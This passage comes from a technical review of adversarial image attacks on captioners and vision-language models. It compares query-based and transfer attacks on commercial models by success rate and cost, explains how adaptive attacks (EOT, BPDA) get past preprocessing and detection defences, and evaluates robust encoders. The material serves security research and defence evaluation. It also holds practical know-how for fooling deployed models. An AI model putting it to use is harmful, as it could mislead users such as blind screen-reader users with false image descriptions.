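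Ai and colleagues report query counts that are hard to believe: 150 in one comparison and 100 to 300 in another. Under their settings, ranking the squares takes 49 queries and a single step takes at least 200 more, so 150 queries would not cover even one step. Four squares at 100 steps each would take about 80,000. The attack can stop early, but it would have to stop almost immediately to match the reported counts. The distortion is also unclear, since the paper gives a limit of 16/255 per pixel value, and replacing part of a photograph with noise would normally change pixel values by much more.

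Other recent work uses the victim's answers to guide an attack on surrogates. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, describe an attack called VISTA that covers 40 regions of the picture with grey squares, one at a time. For each region it asks the model three things: to describe the picture, to check whether the target is present, and to describe the picture after a prompt that suggests the target. With one query for the uncovered picture, this makes

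3 × 40 + 1 = 121 queries

The attack uses the answers to map which regions affect the description most. It then computes the perturbation with gradients from eight public encoders and concentrates it in those regions. The attacker can also ask a local model, Qwen3-VL, the 121 questions and make the image without querying the victim. The table shows success rates on 100 pairs of source and target pictures.

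| Attack | Queries to victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, first stage only | 0 | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Zhao and colleagues, both stages | 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| VISTA with a local model | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA with the victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

An attack counted as successful if the descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture had a similarity of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures in the last row drop to 45%, 40% and 11%.

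Querying the victim to map which image regions matter raised success by only 4 to 6 percentage points over querying Qwen3-VL, a free model that supplied nearly the same information. With 100 pairs per model, the margins of error overlap, so the real benefit could be close to zero. Without the map, success against Claude fell from 70% to 19%.

The 800 queries in Zhao and colleagues' second stage had no measurable effect. Their first stage used a single CLIP encoder and rarely brought the description close to the target, so the second stage had a poor starting point. Text-only search might do better from a stronger start.

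### Can this attacker choose the caption?

Zeng and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees only a captioner's text output can choose the new caption, not just make the caption wrong. In one example, they aimed for "a bird is flying through air", and the captioner, either ViT-GPT2 or Show-Attend-and-Tell, produced "a bird is flying through the air".

However, the choice of target sentence was limited. The words of that target came from the list that Ask had collected for the same picture. When Zeng and colleagues aimed for "a giraffe is eating grass", which used no words from the list, they got "a person is cutting a piece of food". A target about a helicopter produced a caption about a man holding a knife. On ViT-GPT2, the average METEOR score was 0.398 for targets built from randomly chosen words, compared with 0.696 for targets built from the list.

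Ai and colleagues' experiments used target phrases such as "I am sorry", "I do not know" and "Bomb". The experiments show that a text-only attacker can push a model towards a refusal or a single word, but not that the attacker can get a detailed false description. VISTA does try to make the model describe an unrelated photograph, but it uses gradients from surrogate models.

A text-only attacker might be able to get the caption "a quiet street on a sunny day" for the flooded-street photograph, because captions of altered copies would probably mention streets anyway. A sentence about a giraffe would be much harder to get. An attacker who can choose the photograph has more options, since they can look for one whose altered copies already produce the words they need.

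### Can a provider stop the attack by limiting queries?

Zeng and colleagues concede that a provider could defend against their attack by capping the number of queries. Ai and colleagues also name strict query limits and the price of commercial services as weaknesses of their method. *Chain of Attack* (2024) reports that its own attack, which uses only surrogates, sometimes matched or beat Zhao and colleagues' two-stage attack with much less computation.

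Most of these attacks cost little money. Queries to GPT-5 cost Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy about $0.00127 each. The table uses that price to estimate the cost of each attack, and also shows how long the attack would take someone submitting one image a minute by hand.

| Attack | Queries per image | Cost | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA with the victim | 121 | $0.15 | 2 hours |
| HardPatch, as reported | 100–300 | $0.13–0.38 | 2–5 hours |
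| Zhao and colleagues, second stage | 800 | $1.02 | 13 hours |
| Ask, Attend, Attack, last stage only | 1,900 | $2.41 | 32 hours |
| HardPatch, four squares at full length | 80,000 | $102 | 56 days |

A cap on queries would hinder the attacker more than their price. With a limit of a few hundred queries a day, the last stage of Ask, Attend, Attack would take about a week, unless the attacker opened several accounts. A provider could also look for users who submit hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which few honest users would do. Neither measure helps if the attacker can download the captioner, as is possible with Firefox's.

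Query caps do much less against an attack that gets most of its information elsewhere. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried VISTA with only 61 queries to the victim, and it still succeeded on 90% of pairs for GPT-5, 79% for Gemini and 59% for Claude. The attack did slightly better on all three when it used the local model in place of the victim, which left the provider no queries to limit.

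## What if the attacker never touches the captioner and works only on substitute models?

A transfer attacker computes the altered image entirely on surrogate models, and the victim captioner receives it only during the attack. The person posting the flooded-street photograph would need a picture of a quiet street and some public encoders, but no screen reader or test queries. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that people who alter pictures to keep AI systems from reading them are in the same position, because they don't know which models will process the pictures. The drawback is that the attacker gets no feedback on whether the image works. Success depends on how similar the surrogates are to the victim.

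### Show-and-Fool's transfer test

Chen and colleagues tested transfer between captioners in the same paper as their white-box attack. They altered 1,000 photographs using Show-and-Tell, kept the ones that produced the exact target caption, and gave those to Show-Attend-and-Tell. They didn't require the same caption word for word, since two captioners often describe even an ordinary photograph differently. Instead they compared captions in three ways:

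- Similarity to the original: Show-Attend-and-Tell's caption for the altered image against its caption for the unaltered one. The attacker wants this to be low.
- Similarity to the target: Show-Attend-and-Tell's caption for the altered image against the target caption. The attacker wants this to be high.
- Model mismatch: the two captioners' captions for the same unaltered image.

The mismatch score is a practical ceiling on the attack's METEOR score. Each target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had generated for a different photograph. Even if the altered image had exactly the same effect on Show-Attend-and-Tell as that photograph, Show-Attend-and-Tell would produce its own caption for it, and such captions match Show-and-Tell's with an average METEOR score of only 0.300.

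| Attack setting | Mean L2 | METEOR to original | METEOR to target | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (c = 10, margin 1) | 3.3 | 0.201 | 0.138 | 0.300 |
| Strongest (c = 1,000, margin 10) | 21.8 | 0.110 | 0.232 | 0.300 |

At the weakest setting, where the distortion was not much above the white-box attack's 2.2, the captions stayed closer to the original than to the target. At the strongest setting they were closer to the target, but the distortion was about ten times the white-box attack's, which raised the typical change to a pixel value from half a step to about five steps on the 0–255 scale. A margin of 10 makes each target word about 22,000 times as probable as the next most probable word on the surrogate, compared with 2.7 times for a margin of 1. That ratio can be somewhat smaller on the victim without changing the caption.

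Chen and colleagues call these perturbations "highly transferable", which is a little generous. A target score of 0.232 is 77% of the ceiling, but even unrelated captions share some words. The score of 0.110 against the original captions is a rough estimate of that overlap, because the originals and the random targets were mostly unrelated. Measured from that baseline, the attack got about 64% of the way to the ceiling. The paper gives only averages for this test, so it is hard to tell how often the attack worked outright. In one successful example, the surrogate captioned a perturbed picture of a bathroom "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and the victim captioned it "A man on a surfboard in the air".

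The two captioners were also similar, since both used the Inception-v3 encoder and were trained on MSCOCO. Their encoder weights differed only because caption training had adjusted each copy separately, and their decoders took features from different layers. Images that Chaturvedi and Garain made for Show-and-Tell had almost no effect on a Show-Attend-and-Tell model with a VGG16 encoder, although their attack did nothing to encourage transfer.

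Chen and colleagues tested one captioner that uses a different encoder, NeuralTalk2, at an L2 distortion of 38. They report a METEOR score of 0.473 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". This means the attack barely changed the caption if "original" refers to the caption of the unaltered photograph, but that it transferred very well if "original" refers to the caption Show-and-Tell produced for the altered image. They give no mismatch score for this pair of models, which might have shown which reading is right.

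### Why an image made for one model can fool another

Suppose the attacker changes the image by a small step in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss fastest. To a first approximation,

fall in the victim's loss = step length × size of the victim's gradient × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. If the two gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the step is as good as a white-box one. If they are unrelated, cos θ is close to 0 and the victim's loss hardly moves. With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker needs a step ten times as long to get the same effect, which is one reason why transfer attacks usually need larger perturbations.

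*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes the gradients differ. The researchers computed perturbations on a surrogate CLIP model from three starting inputs, which were a real photograph, random noise, and the average of all the images in a dataset, and then added each perturbation to the photograph. Even the perturbations from noise and the average image fooled the surrogate, though those inputs contain almost nothing to recognise. These perturbations transferred fairly well to a second CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, but much less well to ALBEF and TCL, which are vision-language models with a different design.

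So part of what the attack learns has nothing to do with the photograph and works mainly within one family of models. Yu and colleagues call this surrogate-specific bias. Their attack estimates the bias from the average image and removes it from the gradient before each step. They studied this mainly on matching images with texts, where an attack only has to break the match, so the experiment supports the explanation but does not measure how often a chosen caption would transfer.

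The attacker also assumes that the perturbation survives whatever the victim's software does to the picture. Some evidence suggests that it often does. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the attack's success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5, and left it almost unchanged on Claude 3.7, at 68%. All three are old models, and a website that shrinks pictures heavily could weaken the attack more.

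The prompt matters less than it does for many white-box attacks. Most transfer attacks match image features, which the surrogate encoders compute from the image alone, so the attacker only has to guess that the user will ask about the picture. *One Attack to Fool Them All* tested this with questions that its attack had not used. Across six commercial models, average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered images to 16.1% on attacked ones. The wrong answers needn't have described the target picture, so this is stronger evidence that the attack causes errors than that it controls the models' answers.

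The attacker also doesn't need to know how long the victim model reasons before it replies. In the same paper, the success rate against GPT-5.5 was 64% with no reasoning and 70% with reasoning set to high.

### Why several surrogates and cropped views help

Each surrogate's gradient has a part that other models share and a part specific to that surrogate. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates keeps the shared part and partly cancels the rest. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, success on six commercial models rose from 60.0% with one surrogate to 81.4% with three. A fourth raised it only to 82.2%, probably because all four were CLIP models. Adding surrogates from outside the CLIP family produced a larger gain on the GPT-6 models, which suggests that the variety of surrogates matters more than their number.

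Cropping applies the same idea to a single surrogate. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which takes a random crop of the altered image at each step and moves its features towards those of a random crop of the target picture. This gives little reward to perturbations that work only when the whole picture is aligned in one particular way.

Its successor, M-Attack-V2, came from a closer look at those steps. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that two successive crops had almost unrelated gradients even when they overlapped heavily. A vision transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, so shifting the crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, and with them the gradient. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages over several crops before each step. If σ² is the variance of the gradient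 from one crop, K the number of crops and ρ the average correlation between their deviations from the mean, then

variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) × ρσ²

With ten crops and an invented correlation of 0.05, the variance falls to about 15% of σ². Adding more crops can't bring it below 5%, because the deviations the crops share don't cancel. The new attack also crops the target picture less drastically, since a bad crop can cut out the thing the caption is supposed to mention. Instead, it adds a few similar pictures as extra targets. With these changes, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2.

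An attack that fits the surrogates more closely can succeed less often against its targets. Shahgir and colleagues trained a generator called SPARK on 50,400 pairs of pictures to produce a perturbation in a few passes, without computing gradients for each new picture. When they gave it four times as many parameters, its loss on the surrogates fell, even on pictures outside the training set, but its success rate on six open models dropped from 53.4% to 50.8%. They suggest that the larger generator had overfitted to the surrogates.

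SPARK is more useful as a starting point for other attacks. PRAFAttack, which matches features from middle layers as well as the last, succeeded on 61.6% of pairs after 300 steps from random noise. Starting from SPARK's perturbation, it reached 63.4% in 50 steps.

### Results on commercial models

This line of work began in 2023 with Zhao and colleagues. The first stage of their attack did poorly in the VISTA tests. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reran that stage on six commercial models from 2026. It never succeeded on more than 5% of pairs, and a few successes may be due to chance.

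M-Attack reported a success rate of more than 90% in 2025 on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In the same rerun, it reached 40% on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and 24% on GPT-6 Luna, but 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95% on Grok 4.7.

The table adds three sets of results, from September to November 2026, to those already given for VISTA. All three attacks can change each pixel value by up to 16/255, and none queries the victim to make the image.

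| Attack | Success threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-Attack, from *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September) | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |
| M-Attack-V2, from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (October) | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra: 60%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 61% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 97% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 95% |
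| PRAFAttack started from SPARK, from Shahgir and colleagues (November) | 0.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 36.8% | Claude Opus 5.5: 72.1% | Gemini 4 Argon: 50.7% |

As in the tests of VISTA, an attack succeeds if a language model judges the victim's captions for the altered image and the target picture to be similar enough. This is a looser standard than the exact sentence that Chen and colleagues asked for in their white-box tests, and a caption can pass while leaving out much of the target. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra, but only 20% of the captions contained all the keywords that people had chosen for the target picture. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 97% and 48%.

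The limit of 16/255 is also generous. White-box attacks on open models do severe damage at 4/255 or less. When the M-Attack-V2 experiments varied the limit, success on GPT-6 Astra fell from 68% at 16/255 to 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255. Grok 4.7 was far more vulnerable, with 100%, 98% and 57% at the same limits. Changes of 16/255 are also sometimes visible. People who knew that some pictures had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected only 2% of the clean ones.

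These rates are imprecise. Most of the paper's tests use 100 pairs of pictures, and the models' replies vary from run to run, so a difference of ten points may be due to chance. The success rate on GPT-6 Astra is 68% in that experiment and 60% in the table, though the settings appear to be the same. For GPT-6 Luna, the paper gives 58% in one experiment and 76% in another. In a larger test on 1,000 pairs, success was 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna.

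Success rates also depend on the pictures used. The last row of the table is for ImageNet photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places, the same attack succeeded on 17.3% of pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 49.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

As of December 2026, the victim models that Shahgir and colleagues tested are the closest to what people use. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are also recent. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 are several generations old, so results on them are mostly of historical interest.

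Newer models can be easier or harder to attack than older ones. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 99% of pairs against GPT-4o and 100% against GPT-5, but only around 60% against the larger GPT-6 models. Against Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The experimenters used a different model to judge the older victims' captions, but that seems unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

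### How closely related are the surrogate and the victim?

A transfer test is supposed to measure what an attacker can do without knowledge of the victim model. If one of the surrogates contains the victim's encoder, the test becomes gray-box, as in the dispute over the attack by Zhao and colleagues.

Substitute models can still share components with the victims. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use eight surrogates, including the 336-pixel version of CLIP ViT-L/14, which is the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5, one of their victims. Another surrogate is an InternVL model, and InternVL3-8B is also a victim. The attack succeeded 81% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, the highest rate among five open models. Its 73% rate on InternVL3-8B was close to the 72% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 81% shouldn't count as transfer to an unknown model, though the attack clearly doesn't need a matching encoder to work.

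Experiments by Shahgir and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a related surrogate helps. They ran PRAFAttack with three encoders, none from an InternVL model, and again with five, including the one from InternVL3-1B. One victim was InternVL3.5-8B, a later and larger model in the same series. Averaged over three image sets, success was 14.9 points higher with the five encoders on InternVL3.5-8B and 10.0 points higher on the other five open victims. A larger gain on the related model is expected. But success also rose by 13.0 points on Gemma 4, which comes from a different developer, and the second run changed other encoders too, so the related surrogate may account for only a few points.

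Models can be related through their design or their training data. An appendix to *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* has results that help separate the two, although the paper uses them only to choose surrogates. It attacks one encoder at a time and measures how well each attack transfers to the features of every other encoder. Several encoders are CLIP models that OpenAI trained on its own data, and others are CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. The B/32 design, which cuts the image into 32-pixel patches, exists in both versions. The table sorts the surrogates by what they share with each B/32 version.

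| Surrogate | Transfer to OpenAI's B/32 | Transfer to LAION's B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, different data | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Different design, same data | 0.34–0.37 | 0.33–0.34 |
| CLIP, but different design and data | 0.37–0.39 | 0.24–0.27 |
| DINOv2, trained on images without captions | 0.30–0.32 | 0.21–0.25 |

Sharing a design helped a lot in both columns, while sharing training data helped only in the second. The scores measure features, not captions, and cover only two targets, but they suggest that a surrogate with the right patch size can be useful even if its training data differs from the target's. If so, a developer who retrains a public design from scratch on private data gets less protection than one might think.

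For closed models, outsiders can see the effect of the surrogates but not the reason for it. The same paper attacked three older commercial models with pairs of encoders that had the same patch size:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP models, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP models, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP models, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
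| Two DINOv2 models, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

The third pair shows that Claude 3.7 was vulnerable, though someone who tested only the first pair would have concluded that it was almost immune. Its encoder may have had something in common with the 32-pixel models, or the service may have resized pictures in a way that favoured coarser perturbations. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

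A count of queries per image also leaves out queries made while designing the attack. The researchers chose M-Attack-V2's final surrogates by comparing results like those in this table on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack makes no queries for a new image, but its design already reflects how the three companies' models responded to earlier queries. Its results on the GPT-6 models are a fairer test in this respect, because the researchers used older models to choose the surrogates.

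*One Attack to Fool Them All* went further and compared settings on six of the victims used for its main results. The setting it chose had an average success rate of 81.4%, while three alternatives averaged between 72.7% and 75.8%. An attacker who had never seen the victims' answers could not have known which setting was best, so some of that advantage may be specific to these models. The gap may also be partly due to chance in sampling. The alternatives' success rates for each victim are whole numbers, which suggests they were tested on about 100 pairs, while the chosen setting's rates come from the full set of 1,000. A real attacker could still copy the published setting.

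The paper also tried to measure relatedness directly with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether pictures with similar features in one model also have similar features in the other. It works even if one model has 768 features and the other 1,024. The researchers compared two CLIP surrogates with LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5 on 1,000 images and found that the highest similarity was often not between the final layers, so O-Attack matches several late layers.

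Two victims are too few to show whether a higher CKA score predicts a more successful attack. It would help to compute the score for every open victim and compare it with the success rates. Without that comparison, the paper's claim that its results don't depend on a narrow match between surrogate and victim is only partly supported. The attack beat its rivals on all 24 victims, which is good evidence that it transfers widely, but its highest success rate, 95.5%, was on LLaVA-v1.6, which has a CLIP encoder like the surrogates.

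### When transfer fails

In the sharpest reported failure, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded on 96% of pairs against GPT-5 but only 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their explanation is that an attack concentrates on the image regions that matter to its surrogates, while the victim may rely on others. VISTA, which was guided by another model's answers, did much better on Claude.

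That failure may be smaller than it looks. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reports a 42.8% success rate for M-Attack on Claude 4.6 (it cites Anthropic's documentation for Sonnet 4.6), even though it used the stricter threshold of 0.5, which should have lowered the rate. The two papers used different image pairs and perhaps different surrogates, and either difference may have mattered more than anything about Claude, so a single failed transfer is weak evidence about the victim model.

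Seed 2.0 is a more convincing case, because several attacks failed on it in the same experiment. Of the 24 models in that paper, it was the one on which each of the five strongest attacks had its lowest success rate. Four of them succeeded between 12.6% and 23.4% of the time, and O-Attack succeeded 49.2% of the time. But all five attacks rely mainly on CLIP surrogates, so the low rates could mean either that Seed 2.0 resists altered images or just that its features are unlike CLIP's. In the second case, a better-chosen surrogate would succeed, as the 32-pixel pair did with Claude 3.7. Seed 2.0's developer could find out which explanation is right by running a white-box attack, which needs no surrogate.

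## What if the captioner is defended, and does the attacker know it?

An attacker can know every weight of a captioner and still not know that the service blurs each picture first. Papers need to state separately what the attacker knows about the defence, because it can change the results a great deal. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5 an encoder trained to resist adversarial images. The defended model's captions had a CIDEr score of 105.3 under attacks designed against the undefended model, but only 40.9 under attacks designed against the defended one.

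### Three levels of knowledge

What an attacker knows about a defence usually falls into one of three cases:

- Unaware: the attacker computes the image on the undefended captioner, and the defence acts on it afterwards.
- Aware of the type: the attacker knows, for example, that the service adds random noise, but not how much.
- Fully informed: the attacker has the defence's code, settings and weights. If the defence is random, the attacker knows how it draws its random numbers, but not which ones it will draw for a given picture.

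*Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes an attacker unaware of the defence as the standard test for defences that act only when the model is in use. It argues that this is realistic because attackers can download a public model without knowing what a company has added to it. That is fair for a hosted service, but it would not be for an offline captioner like NVDA's, because the attacker could download the defence along with the model.

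Papers also use different names for this attacker, who has all the weights of the undefended model. *Beyond False Stability* calls the setting white-box, DAFAR calls it gray-box, and Malik and colleagues call it black-box in their experiments.

### How a weak defence can look strong

One defence shifts every picture sideways by three pixels and moves the pixels that fall off one edge to the opposite edge. Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) found in *SmoothShift* that small shifts like this undid much of the damage from attacks on LLaVA-1.5. A 14-pixel shift helped far less. The encoder divides the picture into patches 14 pixels wide, so a 14-pixel shift moves whole patches and leaves the pattern inside each one intact.

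The three-pixel shift works because the unaware attacker fitted the perturbation to a different alignment. An attacker who knows about the shift can correct for it. With T for the shift,

T(x + δ) = T(x) + T(δ), where T(δ) is exactly as large as δ

If the defence applies a fixed shift that the attacker knows, the attacker can shift the photograph the same way, compute an ordinary attack on the result, and then reverse the shift. When the defence applies its own shift, the captioner receives exactly the picture that the attacker optimised. A fixed, known shift therefore protects a captioner only if shifted photographs are harder to attack. In tests by Chen, Ouyang and Wu, attacks did the most damage when the attacker had assumed the same shift that the defence used.

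An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. Random defences are harder to adapt to, because one perturbation has to work for many possible draws. The usual method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which minimises the average loss over many draws:

unaware: choose δ to minimise loss(x + δ)

informed: choose δ to minimise the average over draws T of loss(T(x + δ))

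Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker can run the real step but compute the gradient using a smoother function that approximates it, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

An informed attacker can always submit the image that an unaware attacker would have made. If a higher score means better captions, then

score under the best informed attack ≤ score under any unaware attack

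Testing only against attackers who don't know about the defence therefore gives an upper limit on its robustness, and the true value may be much lower.

Research on image classifiers showed that defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a specific defence. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues treats such testing as a basic requirement. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) still describes defences that act at test time as susceptible to adaptive attacks.

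In 2026, Malik and colleagues found similar results for vision-language models. They added random noise to pictures before they reached an ordinary LLaVA model, which raised its scores under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged over noise of the same kind. But they warn that the gain does not extend to a fully informed attacker. It isn't obvious what that attacker would do beyond averaging over the noise, so it helps if a paper describes its adaptive attack in detail.

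Chen, Ouyang and Wu attacked their own defence with BPDA and EOT on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. The attack partly bypassed the defence, and averaging over more random draws generally made it stronger, though accuracy stayed above the undefended model's. Because the test used questions, it doesn't show how well the defence would protect captions.

### Cleaning or rejecting the picture

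*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts defences by whether they change the model's weights during training, change them at test time, or leave them unchanged. Many defences in the last group alter the picture instead. Preprocessing applies an operation such as compression, blurring or rounding. Purification tries to replace the picture with a similar one that lacks the perturbation.

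The table shows some of the CIDEr scores that Chen, Ouyang and Wu report for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO. The attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defence. SmoothShift, the researchers' own defence, smooths the picture with one of three filters and then shifts, rotates or rescales it, choosing at random.

| Defence | Unaltered images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
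| None | 115.1 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| Rounding pixel values | 116.0 | 71.1 | 36.6 |
| Frequency compression | 115.4 | 101.1 | 91.8 |
| F3-v3 (purification) | 100.7 | 73.4 | 68.9 |
| CSR (spectral rectification) | 112.3 | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| SmoothShift | 114.3 | 108.1 | 101.9 |

Against an unaware attacker, plain frequency compression did better than the purifier and barely reduced performance on unaltered images. In SmoothShift, most of the benefit came from moving the pixels. At 4/255, the shifts, rotations and rescaling alone scored 94.0, compared with 65.3 for the smoothing alone.

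In the CSR row, the captions were better at the 4/255 budget than at 2/255. Every image allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so a competent attacker can't do worse with the larger budget. The same thing happened on the three other datasets in the experiment, perhaps because CSR corrects large disturbances more readily than small ones. Whatever the cause, 71.3 can't be CSR's score under the best attack.

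A transfer attacker can also prepare for preprocessing without knowing its settings. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest on fooling driving assistants. Entrants knew that the organisers would JPEG-compress their images before evaluating them, and some optimised their perturbations to survive the compression.

Such preparation doesn't always help. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested transfer attacks against three defences, with and without averaging over random transformations. One defence, DPS, corrects the model's response instead of the picture. The table shows average success rates on four models for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, another transfer attack.

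| Defence | M-Attack | M-Attack with EOT | FOA-Attack | FOA-Attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 38% | 38% | 40% | 46% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 35% | 36% | 46% |
| DPS | 21% | 22% | 22% | 34% |

The paper concludes that EOT substantially helped every method, but M-Attack gained almost nothing from it. Someone who tested these defences with only M-Attack might have decided that they hold up well against an attacker who expects them.

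Detection is another option. DAFAR, the add-on for classifiers, rejects pictures that it can't rebuild accurately. If a picture passes, DAFAR classifies the reconstruction instead, because rebuilding a picture tends to destroy a weak perturbation. A fully informed attacker could add the detector to the loss:

caption loss + c × max(0, reconstruction error − rejection threshold)

When a detector defends the captioner, an attack succeeds only if the picture passes the detector and still gets the wrong caption. Liu and colleagues tested the DAFAR detector on handwritten digits and on tiny photographs from ten categories, so their results are weak evidence about captioning. A detector's errors on unaltered pictures matter more in a screen reader, because a blind user gets no description of a rejected picture.

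### Encoders trained to resist attack

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and adjusts its weights to withstand the attack. TeCoA, an earlier method, does this for CLIP's image encoder with ImageNet's labels. FARE, the method introduced in *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels. It looks for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from those that the original CLIP gives the unaltered picture, then trains the new encoder to reduce that distance:

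choose the encoder f to minimise the average over images x of [max over δ within the budget of ‖f(x + δ) − f_CLIP(x)‖²]

The inner step resembles the encoder-only attacks on captioners. Because the new features stay close to CLIP's, a developer can put the encoder into an existing LLaVA model without retraining anything else. The extra training takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

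The next table gives CIDEr scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO, with attacks at 4/255. The number after each encoder's name is its training budget, so FARE-4 was trained against perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (no defence) | 115.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 105.7 | 30.3 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 115.5 | 31.0 |
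| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 95.7 | 35.3 |
| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 105.3 | 40.9 |

The unaware attacker made the adversarial images for LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. The informed attacker made new ones for each defended model, using that model's exact weights. Scores under the unaware attack are higher than scores on unaltered images because Schlarmann and colleagues tested unaltered images on the full set but ran the attacks on only 500 images.

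The unaware attack does not measurably lower FARE-4's score, but the informed attack cuts its clean score by 60%. FARE-2 leads FARE-4 by about 10 points under the unaware attack and trails it by about 10 under the informed one, so a developer who ran only the unaware attack would choose the less robust encoder. FARE-4 still helps against the informed attack, scoring 40.9 compared with 3.1 for the undefended encoder.

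These encoders resist targeted attacks better. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make the model output six chosen sentences, each on 25 images, with a budget of 4/255 and 10,000 steps. They succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP, three with FARE-2 and none with FARE-4 or TeCoA-4. Malik and colleagues doubled the budget to 8/255, and their targeted attacks largely succeeded against their own retrained copy of FARE-4. Schlarmann and colleagues' claim that stealthy attacks of this kind are "no longer possible" with their encoder is therefore too strong.

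A failed targeted attack can still damage the caption. *Sim-CLIP* (2024), which introduced a similar encoder, tested targeted attacks at 4/255 and reports CIDEr scores of 84.7 for Sim-CLIP-4, 75.3 for FARE-4 and 64.4 for TeCoA-4. Malik and colleagues found that FARE-4 scored higher than Sim-CLIP-4 under untargeted attack, though they retrained both encoders at a higher resolution.

Malik and colleagues argue that keeping the features close to those of CLIP limits how robust such encoders can become. They trained a LLaVA model around each of the AdvXLCLIP encoders, which other researchers had trained on adversarial images with text from the web. The table shows their results on MSCOCO, with their stronger, multi-stage attack in the last column.

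| Encoder | Unaltered images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Sim-CLIP-4 | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| FARE-4 | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, plus adversarial training of LLaVA | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H (larger) | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

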